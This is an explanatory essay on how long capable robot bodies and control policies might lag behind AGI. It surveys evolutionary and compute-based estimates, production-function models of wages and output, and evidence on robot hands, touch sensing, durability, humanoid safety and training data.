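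Epoch AI finds that companies already use self-navigating robots to deliver food and carry goods in warehouses, while most robotic work that involves handling objects remains in the laboratory. The simple evolutionary story doesn't explain this difference either. By that account, navigation should be harder to automate, because animals were finding their way around long before any of them had hands.

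Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in small worlds with fixed rules. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which Narayanan suspects builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years. Moravec listed common sense among the things computers did a million times worse than people. An AI that could do all remote work would need plenty of it, so it would already have solved part of the problem Moravec considered hard. If Narayanan is right, AGI may take longer than enthusiasts expect, but the lag between AGI and capable robots could be shorter.

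### How long the search for better algorithms might take

Even if Erdil is right about the order of automation, robots could replace mechanics one year or thirty years after AI replaces programmers. The order does give a reason to expect a shorter gap, because Erdil expects AI research to be automated early, and automated researchers could then look for the algorithms that robots lack.

The reply is that evolution had a very long time to work. According to Moravec, it took 300 million years to get from tiny creatures about as complex as insects to something like a lizard, another 150 million to reach something like a mouse, 70 million more to reach monkeys, and a further 50 million to reach humans. If those times reflect how hard each stage was, most of the difficulty is in the skills that people share with mice, and finding a way to reproduce them could take a long time even with many capable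 researchers.

But evolution is very slow. Erdil notes that even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread in a laboratory. Moravec allowed engineers only a decade for each of his stages because he assumed progress would follow computing power.

Erdil's 2025 essay gives a rough way to estimate the size of the search, though for human-level AI in general and not for robots. The genome is so small that the brain's training algorithm must be much smaller than 100 megabytes. From the laws of thermodynamics, Erdil also estimates that evolution used at most about 1e45 useful operations to find it. AI developers had used between 1e26 and 1e30 operations in total when he wrote. He doesn't know at what point between that total and 1e45 they would succeed, so he gives each factor of ten the same probability.

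He expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. That covers three of the fifteen factors of ten between 1e30 and 1e45, which gives about a 20% chance of finding the right algorithms by 2030. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, but says the true probability should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

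Erdil doesn't extend the calculation, but if the total kept growing a thousandfold every five years, it would take 25 years to cover all fifteen factors of ten, and the chance of success would reach one half after about twelve years. But 1e45 is an upper limit for a blind search, and it includes the search for reasoning skills that an AGI would already have. Researchers who knew what they were looking for should need much less. The estimate is so loose that it is equally consistent with a lag of two years and one of twenty.

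Research on handling objects also differs from research on reasoning because its results need physical testing. In one way this is an advantage, since a robot can tell immediately whether it has dropped a cup. Narayanan suggests that AI became so good at chess because it could get fast, accurate feedback on millions of attempts, which it can't get for legal arguments. Binder, in *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, adds that a grasp or a small adjustment takes only a second or two, so a fleet of arms or a simulator could try vast numbers of them.

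Physical robot arms can't run faster than real time. Simulators can, but they are still unreliable for contact between objects. Extra computation is therefore a poorer substitute for good algorithms in robotics than in mathematics. A method that needs a thousand times as many attempts might be practical on a computer but take far too long on a robot.

### What the results of 2026 show

Results from 2026 broadly fit the order Erdil predicted. The models connected to robots were already strong at reasoning, planning and using software. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), such models controlled a robot on LIBERO-10, a standard set of manipulation tasks. They did fairly well at placing objects but struggled with precise arrangements and tasks with many steps. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, without any training on the tests, was competitive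 with trained control policies on several benchmarks but far behind them on another.

*RoboColosseum* (2026) found that robots completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, but only 0.4% at tasks rated 9 or 10. General AI models sometimes matched or beat policies built specially for robots, depending on the model and the robot, but neither kind was reliable.

This success of general models is a little surprising if dexterity depends on special algorithms unrelated to reasoning. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which nine models controlled a robot arm directly. On one task, the five stronger models succeeded in at least 70% of trials, and the four weaker ones in at most 25%. The stronger models were better at noticing and correcting for a sagging arm or a misleading camera angle, but they were still too imprecise and inefficient for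 reliable work. General intelligence may also help less with some physical problems than with others. In tests by Du and colleagues, the recovery rate was lower for bad alignment than for bad grasps, even with extra attempts.

None of these scores can be converted into a lag in years. Programming and grasping scores have no common unit, and *RoboColosseum* shows how much a score depends on the choice of tasks. The lag also depends on how fast both abilities improve and the level each must reach.

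Extending past trends doesn't solve this. Erdil warns that for tasks AI can barely do, a straight line through past scores may put success decades or centuries away, although scores have often risen suddenly. His example is a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. It included neither programming nor mathematics, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025. We therefore can't infer from a 0.4% success rate on the hardest tasks in 2026 alone whether robots will be good by 2030 or still poor in 2045.

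## The view that people directed by AI could supply the missing hands

Davidson and Hadshar argue that clumsy robots need not hold back production, because people can do the handling instead. In the first of their three stages of industrial growth after AGI, AI plans the work and instructs human workers as they carry it out. This stage needs progress only in AI's cognitive abilities, so it could begin while robot hands were still poor.

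If a pump fails in a chemical plant and the only person nearby is a former bookkeeper with a camera and an earpiece, an AI could find the fault from the camera feed and the plant's records, tell her which valve to shut, and warn her if she reaches for the wrong bolt. She would supply the hands and the sense of touch, and the AI would supply much of the knowledge that a mechanic spends years learning.

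### How much AI direction could add

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. The best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as the average one, and they think good instructions could bring most people close to that level or beyond it. The number of manual workers might also roughly double, partly because people who had lost desk jobs would look for other work. Together, these changes would raise output to between four and twelve times today's level, and better-run firms would add something more. Davidson and Hadshar say they are uncertain about all of these figures.

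The two- to sixfold range is the most doubtful part. A top bricklayer may be fast because she knows the best order of work, which an AI could tell a beginner, or because she has twenty years of practice, which an AI couldn't pass on. Instruction should help most with diagnosis and planning, and least with jobs that need a trained hand, such as welding. The supply of extra workers is also uncertain. Manual workers already far outnumber desk workers worldwide, so many of the recruits would have to come from subsistence farming. Some former office workers would also rather live on benefits than work on a building site.

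Workers who build ten times as much also need roughly ten times as much steel and cement, which means building more plants to make them. The tenfold figure is therefore better read as the increase the workforce would allow after years of investment than as a jump in the first year.

Autonomous robot factories come second because, in Davidson and Hadshar's view, robots improve more slowly than AI. The computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same. Robots also take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI. But there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, and once AI direction has brought them near it, companies that want more physical labour have to pay for machines. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to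 double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively think robots that built one another could double in number in about a year, even with today's physical technology, if AI labour were abundant.

### One task in twenty

Binder expects robots much sooner, but he also relies on people to do the tasks robots can't. If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers.

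Suppose an economy has 100 workers, with five on each of 20 tasks, and every product needs all 20 tasks in fixed proportions. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, the 95 people who did them can join the five on the last one, so the economy can do twenty times as much of it. If the machines also do twenty times as much of the other 19 tasks, total output rises twentyfold. In general, if a share s of the work still needs people, output can grow by a factor of 1/s before labour runs short.

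How much output could grow depends heavily on the share of labour that people must still do. Maintenance, repair and installation make up about 6% of the labour in Binder's task breakdown. If people had to do all of it, output could still grow almost seventeenfold. If robots could do none of the work that needs movement and dexterity, which is a third of the total, output could only triple.

These factors also roughly indicate how long people could cover for missing robots. If the economy kept pace with electricity generation, which Binder expects to double in about four years and again in another two, it would triple in about five years. Growing twentyfold takes a little over four doublings, which would take eight to eleven years if the later ones took one to two years each. A design delay shorter than that would not make labour the limit on output. But in Binder's model, machines do every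 job from the start, so an economy that still had to train and move its workers would grow more slowly.

Binder adds that by the time production has grown twentyfold, engineers will probably have found a way to automate the last tasks. If they haven't, growth slows to what the human workforce can support.

The arithmetic works only if the freed workers can do the remaining tasks. Those would be the ones that are hardest for robots, such as routing loose cables or working by feel behind a machine, and some of them also take people a long time to learn. AI instructions through an earpiece would only partly help.

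It also assumes the workers are in the right place. The leftover work would be scattered, with ten minutes of cable work at one site and a stuck valve at another a hundred kilometres away. People would spend much of their time travelling or waiting. Companies could reduce this by bringing parts to central workshops, but they might also build new plants wherever land and power were cheap, which could be in a desert or another country.

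Finally, the workers would have to agree to do the job. Binder thinks investors would outbid everyone else for construction workers, and that more people might crowd into factories while the boom lasted. High pay would persuade many people, but it would have less effect on those who had become rich from AI shares or who received a generous public income. A small group that did the one task limiting a vast economy would also have great bargaining power if it went on strike.

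Each of these problems reduces the twentyfold gain but doesn't eliminate it. If only half of the 95 freed workers were able, available and willing to do the last task, about 52 people would be doing it instead of five, and output could still grow about tenfold.

The essay *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reaches a similar result by simulation. It adds a permanent ceiling on the share of tasks that AI can do to an earlier growth model of Davidson's. In the long run, the economy grows only as fast as its slowest task. With no ceiling, growth in world output peaks at 85% a year. With a ceiling of 95% of tasks, growth peaks at 71% and stays above 10% for 47 years. With a ceiling of 60%, it peaks at 23% and falls below 10% after a decade.

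### Why more cognitive work might add little

Some economists expect much less from AI that lacks capable robots, because they treat cognitive and physical work as complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, give the example of a meal, which takes both a cook and a recipe. A better recipe improves the food but doesn't add to the labor available in the kitchen.

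They express this with a standard production function:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is total output, P is physical work and I is cognitive work, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence. The weight τ sets how much physical work matters, and ρ sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, the two are complements. Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, which corresponds to a ρ of −2/3.

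Take τ as one half and start with one unit of each kind of work, so that output is also 1. Now hold physical work fixed and add AI:

| Cognitive work | Physical work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.64 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.83 |

The first tenfold increase in cognitive work roughly doubles output, and the second adds only a quarter. No amount of AI can triple it.

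Binder's result differs because he lets people move into the remaining work, while the table holds physical work fixed. His arithmetic assumes even stronger complementarity, since his 20 tasks can't replace one another at all. People also move between kinds of work in Kording and Marinescu's full model. They count about 30% of US workers as physical workers. If all the others moved into physical work and the machinery used there grew in proportion, physical work would more than triple, and the ceiling in the example would rise from 2.83 to above 9. That is close to Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain, although the match depends partly on the choice of τ.

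The disagreement is mostly about how far physical work can expand. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also treats machines and cognitive work as complements, but it counts robots among the machines and allows either a person or an AI to operate them. Once AI can run every machine, physical production is limited by the number of machines, which factories can increase. Kording and Marinescu expect that increase to be slow. They note that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing considerably, while the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. These figures are reasonable evidence about the cost of robot arms but weaker evidence about their usefulness, because for most of that period nobody had a controller that could make full use of one.

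The figure of 0.6 is also borrowed from an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, because no one has directly measured how easily cognitive work can replace physical work. Kording and Marinescu justify using it by arguing that capital resembles the physical input and labour the cognitive one. That comparison fits a bricklayer poorly, because a bricklayer's labour is largely physical.

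The economists Jones and Tonetti find an even smaller effect. In their model, automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, because tasks are "weak links" and slow progress in the ones people still do holds back the rest. They call the paper very preliminary and used ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation, so the percentages deserve little weight.

### Who would be paid during a lag

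If people supplied the missing hands, their pay would depend on how long robots took to replace them. The economist Pascual Restrepo models the end point in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), where AGI means that computers can do every task with a finite amount of computation, including physical tasks, which they do by controlling machines. He calls a task a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the economy does more of that task or pays an ever higher price for it. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples.

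In Restrepo's model, AI takes over all the bottlenecks as computing power grows. People can still work, but nobody will pay them more than the cost of the computation that would replace them. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Total wages still end up at least as high as before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

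Bara (2025), in a short preprint called *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes this result by letting some physical bottlenecks require infinite computation, so that no amount of it can automate them. Restrepo lets the computation required differ from task to task, but assumes it is always finite. Bara says he is dropping an assumption that all tasks require the same amount, but Restrepo doesn't make that assumption.

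He then combines the two kinds of work in a simpler production function:

Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

C is cognitive work, P is physical work, A is general productivity, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If only people can do the physical work, their share of income settles at β instead of falling to zero, and their wages keep rising with output. If β is one half and the workforce is fixed, quadrupling cognitive work would double both output and wages.

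In Bara's own numerical example, replacing physical work takes a finite amount of computation, and workers eventually lose their share of income. He assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and that computing power grows by about 22% a year. AI can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years, which leaves workers with half of all income. It can take over the physical work after 92 years, and their share then falls to zero.

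The eighty-year lag is an example, not a forecast. Bara cites estimates in which the computing needs of reasoning and robot control differ by a factor of between a hundred and ten million, and the example uses the largest gap. Doubling the growth rate of computing power would cut the eighty years to forty. The model also measures difficulty only in computation, but robots may lack good algorithms, touch sensors or training data, which more chips would not automatically provide.

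The constant share also results from the equation. With the stronger complementarity of Kording and Marinescu, physical work would take a growing share of income as AI became abundant, reaching about 96% in the table above once cognitive work had grown a hundredfold. Owners of machinery would get part of that, so the workers' share would be smaller.

A temporary lag better fits a case that Restrepo covers, in which nobody can automate a task until someone finds the right method, and companies then automate it at once. Before that, the people who do the task earn a premium because their skill is scarce, and once the task is automated, their pay drops to the cost of the computation that replaces them. On this account, electricians might earn very high pay for ten years and then lose much of it almost immediately.

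But the premium depends on other people being unable to do the work. If an AI could talk a former bookkeeper through an electrician's job, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, far more people would compete for such work, and each could charge less. Similarly, in Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, which holds the amounts of machinery and AI fixed, wages rise at first as AI takes over cognitive tasks, then fall as more workers move into physical jobs.

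People who hold this view can therefore accept that robots may lag by years. Output could still grow several times over in the meantime. The lag would mainly limit how far the owners of AI could do without other people, since they would still need millions of workers to turn up at power stations, mines and building sites. A government would also still need people to keep its armed forces running.

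## Whether robot bodies are good enough: hands, touch and legs

How long people would still have to do the manual work that robots can't depends partly on what is wrong with the robots. If the control policy is at fault, an AGI could improve existing machines by sending them new software, but if the fault is in the fingers, skin or legs, somebody has to design, test and build new parts. Brooks makes the most detailed case that the bodies fall short. He is arguing specifically against the promise that humanoids will take over manual jobs without anyone rearranging the work. To do that, robots would need hands about as good as a person's.

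### The signal that nobody records

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. The four kinds differ in how they respond to steady pressure and in how large an area each receptor covers. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and tension. Brooks uses two videos from Johansson's laboratory to show how much people depend on touch. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a loose match from the table, and takes about four times as long.

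Robots learn mostly from video of people's hands or from teleoperation with very crude force feedback, and neither records much about touch. Images show very little about how hard the fingers are pressing, so a network can learn almost nothing about the right force from video, however many hours it is trained on.

Brooks argues that nobody has developed for touch the kind of data preparation that helped neural networks learn speech, images and language. Those networks are usually said to have learned from raw data, but he replies that the data were never raw. For speech, engineers cut the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands, using methods from telephone research, which had established how much of a voice a listener needs. For images, they arranged the pixels in a grid and used networks that detect the same pattern anywhere in it,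 a design modelled on cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text, and writing is itself a technology for sending language to other places and times.

Brooks argues from three examples, and one of them, language, partly weakens his case. He recalls that researchers had long expected a machine to need experience of the world before it could master language, but language models did without it. A reader of his essay asked whether robots might likewise learn to use their hands from enough video. Brooks also accepts that touch can be recorded, and he praises an MIT device that does this. It is a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels resistance at the joints, while sensors in the robot hand record the contact. His argument is therefore more about the data companies chose to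 collect in 2025 than about the limits of what can be recorded.

### How much people manage without touch

A roboticist who commented on the essay drew nearly the opposite lesson from the match videos. The woman had relied on touch all her life, but she found another way to light the match in only about 20 seconds. He expected her to do about as well as before with practice. His own group had built robot hands that handle objects robustly without any sensors, because the soft material yields where a rigid finger would knock the object away. He still agreed with Brooks that dexterity would ultimately require sensing.

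Binder collects similar cases. People with numb fingertips grip harder than necessary and fumble quick movements, but they can hold a brimming glass without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by sight. Others have lost their hands and use a split hook, a prosthesis with two stiff prongs that the wearer controls with a cable. They can feel almost nothing of what they are holding, yet some make a living as farmers, welders or builders. A split hook is cruder than many robot grippers, so Binder concludes that intelligence can make up for a great deal of missing hardware.

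These cases are good evidence of what is possible but weaker evidence of what would be economical, since Binder gives no figures for how fast such people work. People with numb fingertips also still have the sensors in their muscles and the rest of the hand. When another reader mentioned a woman born without touch who works as a law clerk, Brooks answered that her dexterity was very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He doubted that anyone without touch could reach into the inner pocket of a bag and pull out the right object.

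Brooks and Binder disagree less here than they seem to. Brooks denies that a robot without touch could take over every manual job as it is done now. Binder's argument requires only that such a robot could do most industrial work, even if clumsily, in places that engineers can rearrange.

### What touch sensors added in 2026

*DexRemo* (2026) measured how much force sensing helps a robot hand. The hand performed six removal tasks, including work with adhesives, cleaning, and retrieving objects from loose grains. The adhesive and cleaning tasks routinely put tens of newtons on a fingertip, equivalent to the weight of several kilograms. The researchers trained control policies with different inputs and ran each kind of policy 90 times per task on the real robot.

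| Input to the control policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Neither force nor fingertip position | 24% |
| Force, measured relative to the finger | 38% |
| Fingertip position | 44% |
| Force relative to the finger, and fingertip position | 55% |
| Force, converted to directions relative to the wrist | 58% |
| Force relative to the wrist, and fingertip position | 83% |

The difference between 55% and 83% comes from a change of coordinates. A force along the finger points in a different direction when the finger bends, and without the conversion the network has to learn to account for this. The result supports Brooks's view that the form of the input matters a great deal, and it suggests that finding a good form sometimes takes only ordinary engineering.

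Touch helps with some tasks more than others. In *LuxTac* (2026), adding a touch sensor raised a robot's success at putting a peg in a hole from 6 to 13 out of 15 attempts. But sorting smooth cubes from dotted ones hardly improved, probably because the sensing points were more than four millimetres apart. In *Task2Hand* (2026), touch cut the rate at which a robot hand dropped a cylinder from 7.2% to 1.0% in the main tests. The effect on overall success was too small to distinguish from chance, and with a cube, touch improved some results and worsened others.

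A robot may need far fewer than 17,000 receptors. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a hand that turns objects using only 16 on-off touch sensors and no camera, and another that does it with neither vision nor touch. Another survey, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), cites a study in which a hand kept 93% of its performance after its sensors were reduced from 92 to 21. At least for single tasks, these results weaken Brooks's claim that robots will need better touch sensing than any laboratory has built, although none of them involved taking a match out of a box and striking it.

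Companies have also begun to sell touch sensors for machines already in use. Robotiq (2026) announced fingertips with a grid of 28 sensing points for its two-fingered gripper, and says they can detect a small slip by checking 1,000 times a second. Thousands of the company's grippers are in use, so some robots could gain a crude sense of touch without new hands.

But the makers use many incompatible kinds of sensor, which Pei considers a major obstacle to using one hand's touch data to train another. Rich Walker, director of the hand maker Shadow Robot, describes a more basic problem in an article sponsored by a computing company (Smith, in *Handle with care*). He says no engineering science tells a designer what sensing a hand needs to handle a given object well. Telephone engineers had something close to such a science for the voice before neural networks became the standard approach to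 speech recognition.

### Strength and lifetime

Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial work. Factories therefore still mostly use suction cups or two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s.

Strength has improved since then, if the makers' figures are right. Pei lists recent hands that press with 15 to 20 newtons at the fingertip, and one with a rated load of 30 kilograms. Prices have fallen too. A hand with 22 separately driven joints costs about $6,500, while the Shadow hand that many laboratories use costs more than $100,000. A hand that can form many poses isn't necessarily strong, though. One open-source hand can form all 33 standard grasps, but its fingertips press with only about two newtons, roughly the weight of a large apple.

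The weaker point of robot hands is how long they last. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object. Makers of the leading hands rate them for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, but a warehouse robot making 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day would reach those totals in one to two months. Pei warns that we can't tell from these figures how often a hand would need replacing, because makers test with different loads and define failure differently.

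The ratings still give a rough idea of the cost. One hand on Pei's list sells for about $16,000, and its maker claims it lasts at least 300,000 grasps. At that lifespan, each grasp would cost about five cents and a day of warehouse work would cost $430 to $530, well above a warehouse worker's daily pay. A $6,500 hand that lasted a million grasps would cost $50 to $65 a day, and repairing single fingers would reduce that further. So poor durability wouldn't stop an AGI from using jointed hands where they were necessary, but it would make them too expensive for ordinary work.

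Arms don't have this problem. Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) mentions a Sawyer robot, made by his former company, that had run for 35,236 hours (about four years nonstop) in an Oregon factory when it was shut down.

Touch sensors wear out even faster than fingers because they need a soft surface, but there has been clear progress. In *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation*, Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson (2026) covered a soft gel with a thin polyurethane film and pressed a probe into it 45 times a minute with a force of 39 newtons. Two commercial sensors tore within 25 to 35 minutes, or fewer than 1,600 presses. All nine of the new sensors still worked when the researchers stopped the test after five to eight days and more than 320,000 presses each. When the surface wears out, a technician can snap on a new one. Cottrell and colleagues designed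 the test to compare sensors, and say it doesn't predict how long one would last in a factory. Under sandpaper, the new film lasted only two to three hours, though the commercial sensors lasted less than 30 seconds.

Tacta Systems (2026) claims to have a hand that keeps its strength and precision for millions of cycles, as well as a glove that records force and temperature while people work. It plans to put the hand into factories in early 2027. If the claim about the hand is true, Brooks's point about lifetime would be much weaker, but so far the only evidence is the company's own statement.

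### What remote operators show about the body

Teleoperation lets researchers test a robot body with an intelligent controller before any AGI exists. If an operator can do a job through a robot, the body is good enough for that job, and an equally capable AI could do it too. Failure proves much less, because the operator may be struggling with the controls, so teleoperation gives only a lower bound on what a body can do. In one comparison that Pei describes, operators using a vision-based interface never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type, and the best interface yielded 17 times as many successful demonstrations as one of the others.

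That lower bound is already fairly high for light work. In *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026), an operator who could see the robot hand but not feel what it touched tried ten kinds of grasp 20 times each. Each kind succeeded at least 80% of the time, and picking up a dollar bill was among the easier ones.

Autonomous robots provide the same kind of evidence. In 2025 Holson proposed 15 tasks for humanoids, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Brooks cited them as examples of what robots couldn't do. Binder reports that within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then published a harder set, which robots had not yet completed when Binder wrote.

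An AI could also get more out of a body than an operator can. It could read the load on every motor directly, and Pei describes a hand that estimates force this way with an error of less than 0.2 newtons. Brooks says some of the sensing has to be in the skin rather than the motors. He is probably right about the first faint vibrations of a slip, which friction in the gears or tendons could easily hide.

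A successful demonstration shows that a hand can do a task once, but not that the hand can do it quickly or still do it after a month of work.

### Hidden spaces, cables and awkward positions

Suppose a technician has to reconnect a plug she can't see at the back of an electrical cabinet. She finds it with her fingertips, feels which way round it goes, and pushes until it clicks. A robot with poor touch sensing lacks this information, and greater intelligence only partly makes up for that. An AI could study the cabinet's drawings or send in a small camera, but the fingers would block the camera's view at the moment of contact. The hand with 16 touch sensors shows that a robot can turn an object without seeing it, but finding an unseen object among others is much harder. Brooks's objection is strongest for this kind of work, which is also the work Binder is least sure about.

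Routing flexible cable depends more on control. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, Goldberg says that cables, fabric and bags bend in ways that are hard to model, simulate or perceive. Better sensors wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. If you push a pencil across a table with one finger, it soon turns aside, and nobody can predict exactly how, because the motion depends on tiny contacts underneath it. People get around this by surrounding the pencil with their fingers so it can't escape, then closing them. An AGI could use similar tricks with cables, and it would probably understand how they bend about as well as people do. It might still need a quick sense of touch to notice when a cable starts to slip or snag.

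To push hard from an awkward position, a robot mainly needs to brace itself. Binder notes that people can push about three times as hard when braced against something solid as when standing free. A robot could clip itself to the structure or clamp onto a heavy cart, which requires new equipment but no new science. This works less well on a ladder or in a crawl space, where there may be no room for a cart.

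### Why a falling robot is dangerous

Making the robot heavier would help it push, but would also make a fall more dangerous. Legs are one of the successes of robotics. Goldberg describes four-legged robots that cross rubble, roll down stairs and get up again, including one that sells for about $2,000. Brooks objects specifically to full-sized robots that walk on two legs near people.

These robots stay upright by driving stiff legs with powerful motors. When a balance correction fails, the legs are already moving fast and can hit a bystander hard. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away.

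Small humanoids seem safe, but they are a poor guide to large ones. If a designer multiplies every length by s, volume and mass grow by s³, and so does the force needed for the same acceleration. Brooks concludes that a robot twice as tall needs at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance. A fall is worse still, because the larger robot's weight also drops from higher up:

E = mgh, so E grows by s³ × s = s⁴

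E is the energy of the fall, m the mass, g the strength of gravity and h the height of the centre of mass. A robot 90 centimetres tall that weighed 15 kilograms would hit the ground with about 66 joules. At twice the height and the same proportions, it would weigh 120 kilograms and hit with about 1,060 joules, 16 times as much. The strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only as s², so the larger robot also needs proportionally thicker legs, which add weight.

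One reader suggested that a robot could cut power to its motors when it sensed a fall. Brooks answered that the limbs would keep moving, "like an axe falling on you". Cutting the power may also make a balancing robot fall, so the red stop button that safety rules require on industrial robots doesn't suit it. Many companies now make lighter humanoids, but these carry less and can't support an elderly person getting out of bed. Brooks predicts that walking humanoids will remain unsafe at close quarters beyond 2036 unless somebody invents a new kind of mechanism. A commenter who seemed to work for Agility Robotics, which makes a walking robot, thought a robot that could safely work beside people in industry was 24 months away. He pointed out that companies can keep robots behind barriers in the meantime.

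For an automated factory, barriers or wheels are enough. They would be less practical while people directed by AI still did the jobs that robots couldn't. On a building site, robots would carry loads past people connecting pipes and cables, often over ground too rough for wheels. Builders could use four-legged machines or give people and robots separate shifts, but either would slow some of the work.

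### What new software could fix

An AGI that took over the robots of 2026 could quickly improve much of what they do. It could choose better grasps, notice more of its mistakes, make fuller use of motor readings, and handle many cables with the grippers already installed. It might also make hands last longer by using less force. These improvements would apply to light work visible to a camera, which is most of what remote operators have demonstrated.

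The AGI would still need new hardware for fingers that are both strong and durable, touch sensing in hidden places, bodies that can brace themselves, and large walking robots that are safe near people. Faster thinking would shorten the design work, but the parts would still need physical tests.

Durability tests can take weeks rather than years. At the rate Cottrell and colleagues used, a million presses take about 15 days, and a year's worth of warehouse grasps takes about eight weeks. Companies could test many designs at once. If each round of design, manufacture and testing took four months, five rounds would take 20 months. But nobody knows how many rounds a good hand needs, and a test bench doesn't reproduce all the dirt, heat and accidental knocks of real work. It's harder to predict when safe walking robots will be ready, because engineers don't yet have a design to test.

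## Training data from real robots, human video and simulation

Even a robot with excellent hands would need a control policy, and the recordings needed to train one are scarce. How soon AGI could control robots well therefore depends partly on how many recordings it would need and how it could get them.

### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a control policy that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks uses such a model. It cites a Toyota Research Institute study that compared an adapted model with models each trained on a single task. Across 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the adapted model did at least as well as the single-task models on nearly every task.

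Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text what a sponge looks like and what "wipe the counter" means. *Habilis-β* (2026) credits an earlier model, RT-2, with showing that a vision-language model can learn to output robot movements as well as words.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes the remaining steps. The electronics company Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of recordings in homes, shops, offices and factories. People made them with handheld grippers and first-person cameras, so no robot was needed. Another AI model took about two weeks to caption the whole collection, describing how the gripper and the objects moved in each short segment. The network then learned to predict the motion that would turn the scene in front of the camera into the one described in the caption.

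Next, Xiaomi trained the network on about 10,000 hours of further recordings, mostly from real robots. This taught the model to control robot arms instead of handheld grippers, and to follow commands instead of captions. Finally, the team adapted it to four new tasks, including loading laundry and refilling a printer with paper. With less than ten hours of recordings per task on average, it succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence. Each model had only ten attempts per task, so these percentages are rough.

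When the robot runs, the vision-language part processes the camera image and the command. A smaller network produces the motion by starting with random numbers and refining them in five steps into a short sequence of arm movements. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this repeated refining delays the robot's reactions.

Large language models are slower still, so developers often use one only to plan the job and leave the movement to a faster control policy. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, language models handled objects far better when they supervised a policy than when they controlled the arm directly. On average, the pair still did worse than the policy alone, though the best supervisors closed most of the gap. The strongest ones also helped with tasks that the policy couldn't do alone. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) used a learned policy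 for most of its simulated chores and gave 14 to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, which could do some that the policy could not.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train vision-language models. By comparison, the largest robot teleoperation dataset reported by 2025 contained about one year of data.

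A rough check suggests that the first figure is reasonable. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years, and the largest language models train on trillions of words. Goldberg derives the figure from text alone in an interview, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (The Robot Report, 2025), while his essay also counts images. That discrepancy is small compared with a gap of 100,000 to one.

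How long the gap would take to close depends on how fast people collect data. If they add one robot-year every year, it takes 100,000 years, which is the figure that made the argument famous. If the total doubles every year, it takes t years, where

2^t = 100,000, so t = log₂(100,000) ≈ 17

A large fleet would be faster still. If 120,000 robots each recorded 20 hours a day, they would produce

120,000 × 20/24 = 100,000 robot-years per year

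and the gap would close in one year. That many robots is less than a tenth of the yearly humanoid output that Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could bring about by the end of 2030. Goldberg's 100,000 years therefore mostly reflects how few robots were recording in 2025.

Operators would be harder to find than robots. Goldberg told The Robot Report that eight hours of teleoperation yields only eight hours of data. The fleet would need 300,000 people working eight-hour shifts, seven days a week. AGI would remove the need for human operators, though its demonstrations would at first be as clumsy as theirs.

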